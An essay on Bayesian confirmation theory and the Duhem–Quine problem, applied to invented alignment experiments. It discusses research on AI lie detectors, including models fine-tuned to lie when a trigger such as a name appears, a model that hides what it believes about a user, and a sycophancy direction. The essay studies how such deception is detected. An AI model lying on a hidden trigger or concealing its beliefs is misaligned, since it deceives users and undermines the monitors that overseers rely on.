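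For chlorine, this is 0.02 / (0.01 + 0.01 × 1.5) × 9 = 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, so the probability of h is again 0.878. The failure raises the probability of h whenever the top of the fraction is larger than the bottom. With Howson and Urbach's likelihoods, this happens if the prior of a is below 1/2. A chemist who gave the reliability of the measurements a probability of only 0.4 should have become slightly *more* confident in Prout's hypothesis, moving from 0.9 to 0.915, on learning that chlorine weighed 35.83.

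Dorling says the biologist Hal Caswell pointed out to him that a failed prediction could confirm a theory, and that Caswell had met such a case in evolutionary biology. At first this looks like cheating, because if a theory gains whether its prediction succeeds or fails, its supporters can count any result in its favour.

The details of a failure can favour the theory h because a prediction can fail in many ways. If scientists learned only that the prediction was wrong, the probability of h would fall, perhaps only slightly. But they also learn the actual result, which h may explain better than its rivals do. Other results would have counted against h. Strevens (2012) makes the same point in general terms in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. He argues that the evidence e may bear on h in ways other than by refuting the conjunction of h and the auxiliary hypothesis a, and that these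 may matter more than the refutation.

The formula becomes simpler when the rivals explain e equally badly whether or not a is true, as in the chlorine case. Let m be how many times likelier e is under "h without a" than under the rivals. Then

posterior odds on h = m × P(not-a) × prior odds on h

When m is 1, this is Dorling's short formula for a crucial experiment. For h to become more probable, m has to be larger than 1 / P(not-a). The more carefully scientists have checked a, the more strongly the details must favour h.

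One of Dorling's examples is a prediction that depends on a long and delicate calculation. The experimental result is of the predicted kind but the wrong size, and the theorists suspect that the calculation contains a mistake they cannot find. Dorling thinks that even after careful checking, the odds that the calculation is correct may be only about 9 to 1. The probability of a mistake, P(not-a), is then 0.1, so the result supports the theory if it is more than ten times as likely given the theory and a mistake as it is under the rivals. He also imagines Marx correctly predicting an unlikely revolution and getting only the date wrong.

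### The Einstein–de Haas experiment

Dorling's most extreme case is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tests whether magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside a material. If it does, the moving charges carry angular momentum, and magnetising a hanging iron rod should make it twist by a calculable amount. In Dorling's account, the result matched the prediction except that it was off by a factor of two.

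The calculation was too simple for a mistake to be likely, and nobody could think of a disturbance that would account for the difference. Physicists attributed it to some unknown cause. Here a is the assumption that no such cause exists, and Dorling puts the odds on a at 1,000 to 1 or more. He nevertheless holds that the result strongly confirmed the theory, and that physicists took it that way. If there were no circulating currents, the result would be extremely improbable, with or without an unknown cause. If there were both currents and an unknown cause, he thinks the probability of the result would be close to 1.

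Whether this works depends on numbers for which Dorling gives only bounds. He says the likelihood under the rivals is "considerably less than one in a thousand". Suppose, for illustration, that it is 1 in 100,000. With odds of 1,000 to 1 on a, the result multiplies the odds on the theory by about 100. With odds of 100,000 to 1 on a, it leaves them almost unchanged, and with odds of a million to 1 it divides them by ten. So the conclusion requires the result to be more improbable under the rivals than the mysterious cause was, and Dorling's "at least 1000" and "considerably less" do not guarantee that.

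His probability of about 1 for the result, given the currents and an unknown cause, also looks high, since an unknown cause could have changed the twist by any factor. This objection is weaker if e means only a twist of roughly the expected size. That looser description also makes the result more probable under the rivals, but they would still need an explanation of why the rod twisted at all.

Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the factor of two. The explanation partly undermined the original theory, because physicists now attribute most of iron's magnetism to electron spin, which is not a circulating current in the ordinary sense. The experiment was good evidence that magnetism involves angular momentum, but weaker evidence that circling charges produce it.

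### Half the predicted effect in an alignment experiment

Suppose a team believes that one direction in a language model's activations makes the model agree with users' mistaken opinions. The team predicts that suppressing the direction will cut the rate of such agreement from 40% to 10%. The rate falls only to about 25%, half the predicted reduction. On every rival account, the direction has no effect on the behaviour, so suppressing it should change nothing. Here h is the hypothesis that the direction causes the behaviour, and a is the assumption that the team located it accurately and suppressed it everywhere it matters. The inputs below are invented for illustration.

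| Input | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of h | 0.5 | The direction is active when the model agrees too readily, but a bystander could be too |
| Prior of a | 0.7 | The team checked the location, but not at every layer |
| P(e \| h without a) | 0.3 | Incomplete suppression could remove anything from none to most of the behaviour |
| P(e \| a without h) | 0.02 | With no real effect, so large a drop would need a fluke |
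| P(e \| neither) | 0.05 | Clumsy suppression might damage the model and change its answers by accident |

The general formula gives posterior odds of 0.3 / (0.05 + 0.02 × 7/3), or about 3.1. The probability of h rises from 0.5 to 0.76, while that of a falls from 0.7 to 0.12. If the prior probability of h were 0.3, it would rise to 0.57. If incomplete suppression had only a 0.1 chance of producing this result, the probability of h would stay at about 0.5. If the team had checked its method thoroughly enough to raise the prior probability of a to 0.95, the same half-sized effect would lower the probability of h to 0.41.

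A different failure would have counted against h. If the rate had stayed at 40%, the probability of h would have fallen to 0.09. This assumes that the result had a likelihood of 0.3 if h was true and a false (the team might have missed the direction almost entirely), 0.95 if a was true and h false, and 0.85 if both were false.

The rise in the probability of h to 0.76 also depends on the claim that the rivals predicted no change. Perhaps suppressing *any* direction disrupts the model enough to make it agree less often. If that gives e a likelihood of 0.2 whenever h is false, the probability of h falls to 0.31 instead. The team can check this by suppressing a random direction by the same amount and seeing whether the rate stays at 40%.

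## Strevens: separating the effect of the refutation from everything else

The posterior of 0.878 for Prout's hypothesis reflects both the failed prediction, which lowered the hypothesis's probability, and the near miss, which raised it. Strevens (2001), in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, objects that such a figure does not solve the Duhem–Quine problem, because it does not show how much of the change in h's probability is due to the failure.

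For this reason Strevens says that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. A follower of Quine can accept every line of Dorling's lunar calculation and agree that someone with definite probabilities for all four combinations will end up with a definite probability for h. The follower denies only that there is a principled way to divide the blame for the refutation itself, and the lunar calculation does not separate the effect of the refutation from the effect of whatever else the moon's acceleration revealed about Newton's theory.

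### Two findings in one report

Strevens makes his case with a story about an invented scientist called Newstein. The lie detector will serve the same purpose here. Suppose that the team's results arrive in a two-page report. The first page says that the probe scored 50% on new topics. The second says that another laboratory, using a different method and different data, has found the same direction in the model's activations and concluded that it represents deception. Let the second finding be ten times as likely if h is true as if h is false, whether or not the probe's test was sound. (The ten is invented. It is no higher because the two laboratories might share a mistake.)

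The first page lowers the odds on h from 3/2 to 3/8, as before (a probability of 0.27). The second page multiplies those odds by ten, which raises the probability to 0.79. If e is the whole report, e refutes the conjunction of h and a, but the probability of h still rises from 0.6 to 0.79. Nobody would conclude that failing the test had helped the probe's case. If the second finding were only twice as likely under h as under its negation, the probability would end at 0.43, and a reader who saw only that number might mistake it for the effect of the failure alone.

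The report in this example could be split into two parts, one for each effect, but the weight of chlorine is a single number, so the effect of the refutation has to be separated from the other effect mathematically.

### The partial posterior

Strevens asks what the probability of h would become if e did nothing except refute the conjunction. That is the probability of h supposing only that h and a are not both true. Call it Q(h), the partial posterior:

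Q(h) = P(h | not both h and a)

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the probability that h is true and the conjunction false, divided by the probability that the conjunction is false. If h is true and the conjunction is false, a must be false, so

Q(h) = P(h without a) / (1 − P(h and a))

The probability of "h and a" is P(a | h) × P(h), and that of "h without a" is the rest of P(h), or P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)). Substituting these gives Strevens's formula:

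Q(h) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

The formula for a is the same with h and a exchanged. If h and a are independent and have priors of 0.9 and 0.6, Q(h) is 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46, or 0.783, and Q(a) is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46, or 0.130. Dorling's short formula for a crucial experiment gave the same two numbers.

They agree because Q is the ordinary posterior whenever the three surviving combinations make e equally likely. Let that shared likelihood be L. By Bayes' rule,

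P(h | e) = L × P(h without a) / [L × P(h without a) + L × P(a without h) + L × P(neither)]

L cancels, and the three probabilities left in the denominator add up to 1 − P(h and a), which leaves Q(h). The same steps work for a. The proof does not require L to be large or small, or h and a to be independent.

### How the refutation divides the blame

Strevens infers from the formula that the probability of h always falls, unless h was already certain or the conjunction already impossible. He also infers that the fraction lost is smaller when h was more probable to begin with and larger when P(a | h) is higher. With P(a | h) at 0.6, a theory that starts at 0.9 loses 13% of its probability, one that starts at 0.5 loses 43%, and one that starts at 0.3 loses 51%. If P(a | h) rises to 0.95, the theory that started at 0.9 falls to 0.31. If a is certain given h, Q(h) is 0 even when h started out highly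 probable.

The same applies to a, so the less probable of the two hypotheses takes more of the blame. Strevens admits that this is conventional wisdom, but he thinks it was worth deriving because Quine and others had made even this platitude look doubtful.

The advantage of a high prior is partly an effect of the scale, however. In odds, the formula becomes

Q odds on h = P(not-a | h) × prior odds on h

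The prior of h does not appear in the multiplier. All three theories above have their odds multiplied by 0.4, and the one that began at 0.9 seems to lose less only because the same change in odds moves a probability less when it is near 1, as Dorling warned. A high prior for h instead lowers the odds of a, which are multiplied by P(not-h | a). With priors of 0.9 for h and 0.6 for a, that multiplier is 0.1.

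There is also an exact rule for how the loss is shared, which takes one line of algebra. Write c for the prior probability of "h and a". Then

P(h) − Q(h) = P(not-h) × c / (1 − c)

P(a) − Q(a) = P(not-a) × c / (1 − c)

The two losses are therefore in the ratio P(not-h) to P(not-a). Someone who gave not-h a probability of 0.1 and not-a a probability of 0.4 should take four times as much probability from a as from h, as happened above (0.47 against 0.117). If h and a are not independent, c changes and so do both losses, but their ratio stays the same. So the probabilities a person assigns to h and to a are enough to determine how the refutation divides the blame between them. This is a fairly strong reply to Quine, provided that he accepts the two probabilities.

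### The moon and chlorine again

Since e refutes the conjunction, a person who learns e could learn it in two steps, finding out first only that h and a are not both true and then everything else about the result. The first step takes P(h) to Q(h). The second multiplies the odds by m, the number of times likelier e is under "h without a" than under "not-h" as a whole:

posterior odds on h = m × Q odds on h

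The m in the chlorine section applies to the special case in which the rivals explain e equally badly whether or not a is true. The next table separates the two steps for the four cases so far. It uses the invented inputs given earlier for the lie detector and for the direction that had half its predicted effect.

| Case | Prior of h | Q(h) | m | h after all of e | Prior of a | Q(a) | a after all of e |
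|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon's acceleration | 0.9 | 0.783 | 2.4 | 0.897 | 0.6 | 0.130 | 0.003 |
| Weight of chlorine | 0.9 | 0.783 | 2 | 0.878 | 0.6 | 0.130 | 0.073 |
| Lie detector at 50% | 0.6 | 0.310 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.7 | 0.483 | 0.51 |
| Half the predicted effect | 0.5 | 0.231 | 10.3 | 0.76 | 0.7 | 0.538 | 0.12 |

The moon and chlorine have the same Q values because they have the same priors. The refutation alone would have lowered the probability of either Newton's theory or Prout's hypothesis to 0.783, and the rest of the evidence raised it most of the way back. For the moon, this was the lack of rivals that could explain the acceleration, and for chlorine it was the near miss.

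Strevens would say that the refutation lowered the probability of Newton's theory, and that the weakness of its rivals then raised it most of the way back. So the best-known feature of Dorling's example, that the theory's probability barely fell, doesn't show how the refutation itself divides the blame. Dorling could answer that astronomers were right not to blame Newton's theory precisely because its rivals were weak. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* (2024) compares the two models and concludes that Dorling's is preferable.

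Someone deciding what to believe should surely use the total change in the probability of h, since it would be a mistake to leave out evidence just because it reached h by another route. But people also argue about what a particular failure shows. Defenders of the direction in the last row could correctly say that the experiment as a whole left their hypothesis stronger, but not that the failed prediction did it no harm. The failed prediction cut the probability of h by more than half, and h recovered only because no rival account had predicted such a large drop.

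### Why h and a are seldom independent

Dorling assumed that h and a are independent. People sometimes defend this assumption by pointing out that the two concern different things, such as a law of gravity and the arrangement of the planets. Strevens thinks this might justify independence before any evidence comes in, but not afterwards.

Strevens argues that evidence makes h and a dependent, even if they were independent at first. If they were still independent, learning that a is false would not change the probability of h. But scientists have usually relied on a in earlier tests of h. If a is false, those tests lose most or all of their value, and if they had supported h, the probability of h should fall.

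This can easily happen with the lie detector. The prior of 0.6 for h rested mainly on the probe's good performance in training. Suppose the people who labelled the answers often mistook the model's honest errors for lies, in both the training data and the test set. Then the test was unsound, and the good training score was never much evidence that the probe had found deception. Defenders who blame the labels should therefore expect to lose some of their earlier evidence for h. We can represent this by keeping the priors at 0.6 and 0.7 and raising P(a | h) from 0.7 to 0.8, an invented value at which finding a fault in the test would lower the probability of h from 0.6 to 0.4. The refutation then lowers the probability of h to 0.23 instead of 0.31.

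The formula for Q already allows for this, since it contains P(a | h) rather than P(a). Strevens needs the two to rise and fall together, so that a well-supported auxiliary still exposes h to more blame. He grants that the mathematics does not guarantee this, but argues that it holds for typical pairs of h and a, because whatever makes a more plausible will normally also make it more plausible to someone who accepts h.

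His argument is weaker where nobody relied on the auxiliary before, or where its failure would have made no difference. This is probably true of Dorling's lunar auxiliary, because a disturbance of the earth's rotation just large enough to explain the missing acceleration would have spoiled very few of the earlier successes of Newton's theory. Similarly, scrambled labels in the test set alone would not change the probe's training score. With priors of 0.9 and 0.6, the independence assumption also matters as little for Q(h) as it did for the chlorine posterior, since Q(h) stays between 0.75 and 0.80 however strongly h and a are correlated, positively or negatively.

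### Results that count against the conjunction without refuting it

Few real results strictly refute anything, and a good probe can do badly on a short test by chance. Strevens extends his account to such cases with a rule devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for evidence that changes the probability of a claim without settling it. In the form given by Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, where P′ stands for probabilities after the change, the rule is

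P′(A) = P(A | E) × P′(E) + P(A | not-E) × P′(not-E)

Let E be the claim that h and a are both true, and let c′ be its new probability. Supposing E, h is certain. Supposing not-E, the probability of h is Q(h). Jeffrey's rule then gives

P′(h) = c′ + Q(h) × (1 − c′)

If c′ is 0, this is Strevens's original formula, and if c′ equals the old probability c, nothing changes. Between these values, the drop in h's probability is proportional to the drop in the conjunction's. A result that halves the probability of the conjunction therefore lowers the probabilities of h and a by half as much as a refutation would.

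In the earlier example, a probe that is generally right 80% of the time has a probability of 0.03 of getting five or fewer right out of ten. For a probe that guesses, the probability is 0.62. If we assume, for simplicity, that the probe is reduced to guessing under all three of the other combinations, the probability of the conjunction falls from 0.42 to about 0.04. The probability of h falls from 0.6 to 0.34, and that of a from 0.7 to 0.50. A strict refutation would have left them at 0.31 and 0.48, so ten items lower the probabilities nearly as much as two hundred. With six right out of ten and the same assumptions, h would fall only to 0.47.

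The rule also covers successful experiments. If e is L times as likely under "h and a" as under each of the other combinations, the odds on h are multiplied by L × P(a | h) + P(not-a | h). The result supports h when L is above 1 and counts against h when L is below 1. In both cases the effect grows with P(a | h), so a team that checks its labels and tuning before a test will learn more about its method from the result.

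Hartmann notes that Jeffrey's rule holds only under a "Rigidity Condition". The probability of h given that the conjunction is true, and its probability given that the conjunction is false, must both stay the same when the probability of the conjunction changes. This is again the assumption that e affects h only through the conjunction. In the ten-item test, it would fail if, for example, the five wrong answers were all about one topic and that pattern was itself a clue to what the probe had learned.

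### When Q can replace the ordinary posterior

Q always gives exactly the effect of the refutation alone. Whether it is also a good estimate of what someone should believe after learning e depends on m. If m is between 1/2 and 2, a hypothesis for which Q is 0.783 has an ordinary posterior between 0.64 and 0.88. Q equals the ordinary posterior for both h and a only if all three surviving combinations give e the same likelihood, except in the unusual case where one of them had a prior probability of zero.

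Strevens thinks that the assumption is reasonable in many famous cases. The irregular orbit of Uranus, for instance, counted against Newton's theory only by showing that the theory gave the wrong orbit in a solar system of seven planets. Gershman, who uses the formula to study why people's beliefs survive contrary evidence, says that exceptions are "probably rare". The table above hardly bears this out. Of its four cases, only the lie detector has an m anywhere near 1. (Those cases are not a random sample, since Dorling and Howson and Urbach picked theirs to show a theory surviving.)

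Strevens acknowledges a suspicion of circularity here too. To judge that e bears on h only through the refutation, one apparently has to trace the effect of evidence on a single hypothesis, which Quine said could not be done.

Strevens defended his idealisation partly by arguing that a precise observation is improbable whichever of the surviving combinations is true. Its likelihoods are then all close to zero, and so close to one another. In 2005 the philosophers Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that the idealisation is much stronger than it looks.

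The arithmetic supports them. The posterior depends on the ratio of the likelihoods, which is why Dorling's factor k cancelled, and one likelihood can be fifty times the other even when both are tiny. So the improbability of e alone gives no reason to expect Q and the ordinary posterior to agree.

Strevens replied with a general proof that Q approximates the ordinary posterior under suitable conditions. Any such proof can work only if m is close to 1, or if the hypotheses are so nearly certain, or so nearly ruled out, that a wrong value of m barely changes their probability. Sometimes there is a good reason to expect m to be near 1. If a is false, many other auxiliaries could take its place, and if h is false, many rival theories could be true, each with its own auxiliaries. Only some members of each group would lead to e. If nobody knows of a reason why e would be more typical of one group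 than of the other, it is sensible to give e about the same likelihood in both. Astronomers did have such a reason in the lunar case, because they had worked out what several of the rivals implied.

The restriction to nearly certain hypotheses is less satisfactory because of a distinction behind Fitelson and Waterman's objection. Error Statistics' *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013) traces it to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who noticed that to "confirm" a hypothesis can mean making it firm (highly probable) or making it firmer (more probable than before). Questions of blame are about how a result changes a hypothesis's probability, and a result can lower that probability while still leaving it high.

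An estimate can be close to the right posterior and still get the change in probability badly wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that h has a prior of 0.99, a has a prior of 0.6, and m is 5. Q(h) is then 0.975 and the ordinary posterior is 0.995, a difference of only 0.02. But the odds on h fall by 60% according to Q, when they should double. In the lunar case, too, the drop in the probability of Newton's theory according to Q is more than forty times the drop Dorling calculated.

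In their 2007 rejoinder, Fitelson and Waterman called Strevens's reply useful but said it had not dealt with their most important worries, and they set him a revised challenge. They seem to be right that a failed prediction alone doesn't justify assuming that m is near 1. The assumption needs an argument in each case, using the same likelihoods that Dorling's method requires, and anyone who has those likelihoods can calculate the ordinary posterior instead of approximating it. Their objection doesn't undermine Q as a measure of how much of the change is due to the refutation, which is what Strevens originally wanted to isolate.

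### Does the condition hold for a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Failure on a benchmark is often quite likely, because most new methods do not do what their developers hope. Benchmarks therefore seem at first to fall outside Strevens's account, since he appealed to results with probabilities close to zero.

Q is a better approximation when the failure was likely than when it was unlikely, because likelihoods near 1 can differ only by a small factor, while likelihoods near zero can differ by any factor. If a failure has a probability of at least 0.8 under each surviving combination, m must lie between 0.8 and 1.25. With the lie detector's priors of 0.6 and 0.7, the probability of h then ends between 0.26 and 0.36, compared with 0.31 under Q. Gershman sets the likelihood at 1 for every surviving combination, so failure is certain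 unless h and a are both true.

To justify part of this, he assumes that the only alternatives to a that have any probability are those that would have produced the observed result. He defends this "consistency assumption" as a description of how people think, since they tend to consider few explanations at a time and to prefer deterministic ones. In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. The assumption is dangerous as advice for a team whose method has just failed, because after the fact it is easy to think only of the faults that would have ruined the score and forget the many small ones that would have let a good method pass.

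The next table shows how much this affects the result. A team predicts that a method will reach a certain score on a benchmark, and e is only the fact that the method fell short. The priors are again 0.6 for h and 0.7 for a, and all the likelihoods are invented.

| Situation | P(e \| h without a) | P(e \| not-h) | m | h after e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard benchmark, and most faults ruin the score | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.32 |
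| Hard benchmark, but half the faults are harmless | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Easy benchmark that most methods pass anyway | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.57 |

In the first two rows, the 0.85 allows for some chance that a useless method reaches the score by luck. Q is accurate in the first row but too high in the second. In the third row, a method that does not work for the stated reason would still usually pass, so a failure suggests mainly that something went wrong with the run. The probability of h hardly moves from 0.6, and Q, at 0.31, is much too low. If a method that works for some other reason passed only half the time, so that P(e | not-h) was 0.5, the probability of h would fall to 0.45.

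The exact score on a benchmark can also matter more than the fact that the prediction failed. Suppose the team predicted 80%, and the model scored about 62% before anyone applied the method and 62% with it. If the method is useless, the score should stay within a couple of points of 62%, so each whole-number score in that range has a likelihood of 1/5. If the method is sound but the test was faulty, the score might land anywhere below 80%, so each whole-number score has a likelihood of about 1/80. Then m is 1/16, and the probability of h falls from 0.6 to 0.03. That drop is probably too large, because some faults, such as a setting that switches the method off, would also leave the score unchanged. If half of the faults did so, the probability of h would fall only to 0.19.

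The same run can therefore leave the probability of h at 0.32 for someone who hears only that the method missed its target, and at 0.19 or 0.03 for someone who also knows that the score did not change. Both have reasoned correctly from what they were told, but a researcher who knows the score must use it, so the refutation is only part of their evidence.

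## Which inputs decide the verdict on an alignment method

Dorling's and Strevens's main formulas both assume that h and a together rule out the observed result. This assumption suits celestial mechanics, where a theory and its auxiliaries imply a definite position for the moon. Alignment hypotheses rarely imply anything so definite, so a formula for alignment experiments has to allow for failures that happen even when h and a are both true.

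### The formula with all four combinations

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, by listing every way in which e could arise:

P(h | e) = [P(e | h and a) × P(h and a) + P(e | h without a) × P(h without a)] / P(e)

P(e) = P(e | h and a) × P(h and a) + P(e | h without a) × P(h without a) + P(e | a without h) × P(a without h) + P(e | neither) × P(neither)

The numerator for the posterior of a instead contains the products for "h and a" and "a without h". Gershman first leaves P(e | h and a) free, then sets it to 0. If the other three likelihoods are also equal to one another, the result is Strevens's Q.

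Six numbers are enough to apply the formula, though it contains eight. The four prior probabilities add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. Multiplying all four likelihoods by the same number doesn't change the result, so only their ratios matter. If h and a are independent, five numbers are enough.

P(e | h and a) depends on how strong a result the team predicted. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found an error in how the released code set the probe's threshold. After correction, the probe caught 73.2%. A team that had predicted 90% would have had to record a failure, although the probe did far better than chance.

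### Changing one input at a time

The next table returns to the lie detector, with e recording only that the probe failed its test. The prior of h is 0.5, because a probe that learned a shortcut could also score well in training, and because prior odds of 1 make the effect of the evidence easy to see. The prior of a is 0.7, as before. The first row assumes that the probe cannot fail if h and a are both true, and must fail otherwise. Each later row changes one assumption. All the inputs are illustrative.

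| Change | When it would be reasonable | h after e | a after e |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Test faults and shortcuts both make the probe fail | 0.231 | 0.538 |
| P(e \| a without h) = 0.02 | The test contains the same shortcut as the training data | 0.489 | 0.023 |
| Prior of a = 0.9 | The team checked the labels, layer and cut-off separately | 0.091 | 0.818 |
| Prior of a = 0.4 | Nobody is sure what the model believed | 0.375 | 0.250 |
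| P(e \| h without a) = 0.5 | Half the possible faults are too small to matter | 0.130 | 0.609 |
| P(e \| h and a) = 0.2 | The target was demanding, or the test was short | 0.306 | 0.583 |
| P(a \| h) = 0.8, P(a \| not-h) = 0.6 | A fault in the test would also weaken earlier evidence for h | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| P(a \| h) = 0.6, P(a \| not-h) = 0.8 | The fault is one that h itself makes more likely | 0.286 | 0.571 |
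| Prior of h = 0.8 | Earlier tests had excluded the obvious shortcuts | 0.545 | 0.318 |

With the starting values, the failure multiplies the odds on h by P(not-a), which is 0.3. Odds of 0.3 are a probability of 0.231.

If a probe that had learned a shortcut would almost never fail this test, the probability of h barely changes and that of a falls to 0.023, much as in the lunar case. The prior of a matters a great deal when the rivals predict failure. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.9 then lowers the final probability of h from 0.375 to 0.091. If the rivals have only the 0.02 chance of producing the failure, the same change lowers it from 0.497 to 0.459. So researchers who disagree about how carefully a team ran its test will disagree about the method mainly when the failure would be likely if the method did not work.

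The value of 0.4 is not unusually pessimistic for this kind of test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model told to play a liar may be role-playing rather than deceiving, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes, so that a supposed lie is sincere. A model may also give false answers by reflex. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a test of this type from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies and honest answers. The benchmark's developers fine-tuned models to answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt opens with a trigger, such as a male first name. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar model that gives wrong answers to anyone called Alice. They think it has probably learned a response to the name and is not trying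 to make Alice believe anything. Liars' Bench does not require strategic deception. It counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

Blaming a fault protects h only to the extent that the fault would have caused the failure. If half the possible faults are harmless, the posterior probability of h is 0.130 instead of 0.231. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) gives a rough idea of how often one particular fault causes a failure. In its experiment, models play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, that they should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the answer the game calls for are opposites with a rival but always the same with an ally, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could have learned either.

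Jayabahu measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards scores 0. In eight of the ten main configurations, the probe trained on allies scored 0.165 or less with rivals. In the other two it scored 0.815 and 0.969, despite the same training flaw. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 in all ten. If the likelihood of failure given the flaw is 8 in 10, h in the table ends at 0.194. But the ten configurations are not a random sample, and two less deceptive configurations outside this group did not give backwards results either, so the true likelihood could well be lower.

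Noise in the method has the opposite effect. If a good probe in a sound test would still fail 20% of the time, h ends at 0.306, and if it would fail 50% of the time, h ends at 0.394. If it were certain to fail, the result would provide no evidence and h would stay at 0.5. Defenders can therefore reasonably object that a target was too demanding, but in that case the failure should also have done little to support the critics.

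### Why Newton's protection is usually missing

Newton's theory survived the moon's acceleration because its rivals did not predict the acceleration either. The main rival to "this alignment method works" is "this method does not work", which usually does predict a failed test. P(e | a without h) is then close to 1, far from Dorling's 1/1000, so only the prior for h and doubts about the test can protect h from blame.

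Dorling drew this contrast between astronomy and the social sciences, where most of Marx's rivals had expected living standards to rise. Marxists could not easily blame the auxiliaries either, because to predict a revolution at all, Marx had to be nearly certain that employers would not become generous and that workers would not gain power within the system. With priors of 0.5 for h and 0.99 for a, and equal likelihoods, the probability of h would fall to 0.01.

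In Dorling's other example, Sigmund Freud inferred from a patient's dream that the patient had witnessed a particular scene between his parents in early childhood, but the parents denied it had happened. (Dorling calls the patient little Hans, but the dream he describes belongs to another of Freud's cases, the Wolf Man.) A Freudian could reply that the parents had repressed the memory. But their denial is almost certain if Freud's theory is false and the parents are honest, so it greatly lowers the theory's probability unless repression was already quite likely.

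The reply also makes h and a dependent, because repression is one of Freud's ideas and is more likely if his theory is true. In the table, a dependence of this kind raises the final probability of h slightly, from 0.231 to 0.286. Dorling thinks one could restore independence by specifying, without using Freud's theory, the circumstances in which parents would be unable to report such a memory. Otherwise, he says, no evidence could bear on the theory.

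Dorling's own paper contains a physics experiment in which the theory had no more protection than Marx's, so the dividing line is not really between sciences. Quantum theory predicts certain correlations that its rivals, the local hidden-variable theories, exclude, and an experiment by Richard Holt failed to find them. Dorling supposes that the experimenters gave quantum theory a prior probability of 0.45 and the soundness of their apparatus 0.8. An insensitive apparatus would also have hidden the correlations, so the result was certain unless quantum theory was true and the apparatus sound, a combination the result ruled out. The probability of quantum theory falls to 0.14 and that of a sound apparatus to 0.69. In fact, quantum theory was right and the apparatus was at fault.

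A probe that detects nothing is in the same position as Holt's apparatus. But whether a probe that has learned the wrong thing will fail depends on the test, and much recent work on lie detectors examines this problem. In the clearest case, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026) asked language models questions while the models played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In one version of the test, every false answer followed the character's prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant's prompt, so a probe that reacted only to the prompt could have scored perfectly. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

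The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. One of the earlier probes fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another from 0.901 to 0.328. In a further test, the correct answer used round brackets where the user had asked for square ones, and the wrong answer followed the instruction. Nearly every earlier probe scored well below chance, which suggests that the probes had partly learned to detect obedience. Someone who suspected this beforehand would have given P(e | a without h) a high value for the formatting test but a low value for the version with separate prompts, because a probe can pass that version without detecting truth.

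A team that chooses the easier version risks little damage to its method from a failure, but also gains little support from a success. If a shortcut has only a 2% chance of failing, it has a 98% chance of passing, and with the table's other values a pass raises the probability of h from 0.5 to just 0.505. A test with only two outcomes cannot both limit the damage from a failure and provide strong support after a success. Newton's theory had both advantages because the moon's acceleration could have taken many values, and rival theories were unlikely to produce the observed one. This helped Newton's theory both when Laplace seemed to have predicted that value and when Adams showed that he had not.

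### When every method fails

If an alignment method fails a test and other methods that normally succeed fail it too, the more likely explanation is a fault that they share, such as bad labels. The hypothesis that the first method does not work predicts that method's failure, but gives no reason to expect the others to fail.

Suppose the team also runs an older detector with a good record, which fails 5% of the time in a sound test and 90% of the time in a faulty one, because wrong labels spoil nearly any score. Assume that these chances do not depend on h or on the new probe's result. The starting values from the table then give the following results.

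| Result | h afterwards | a afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The new probe fails | 0.231 | 0.538 |
| The new probe and the older detector both fail | 0.470 | 0.061 |
| The new probe fails and the older detector passes | 0.041 | 0.917 |

When both fail, h recovers almost to its prior of 0.5 and a takes nearly all the blame, because the rivals to h did not predict the second failure and so lose their advantage. This holds only if the older detector is reliable. If it would fail half the time even in a sound test, h ends at 0.303 and a at 0.393. Similarly, if ten untried methods fail together, the test may be sound and all ten methods bad.

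Something like this happened with lie detectors. On Liars' Bench, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues found that two quite different types of detector performed near chance in many settings. One read the model's activations, and the other used the probabilities of its answers to follow-up questions. Cooney and colleagues then examined seven families of "model organisms", models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour. For most of these families, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. (Kretschmar's team had checked the beliefs of its own models.) A detector that reports no lie is correct if the model does not believe the opposite of what it says.

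Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models whose beliefs they could read in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. One model believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender if she asks. This should raise the prior of a, and in the earlier table a higher prior for a counts against h. The detectors had median balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, where 0.5 is chance) of 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told the original models to lie. On the new models, the two earlier types of detector still did poorly, scoring 0.52 and 0.50, and a new probe that asks the model whether it has just lied scored 0.65.

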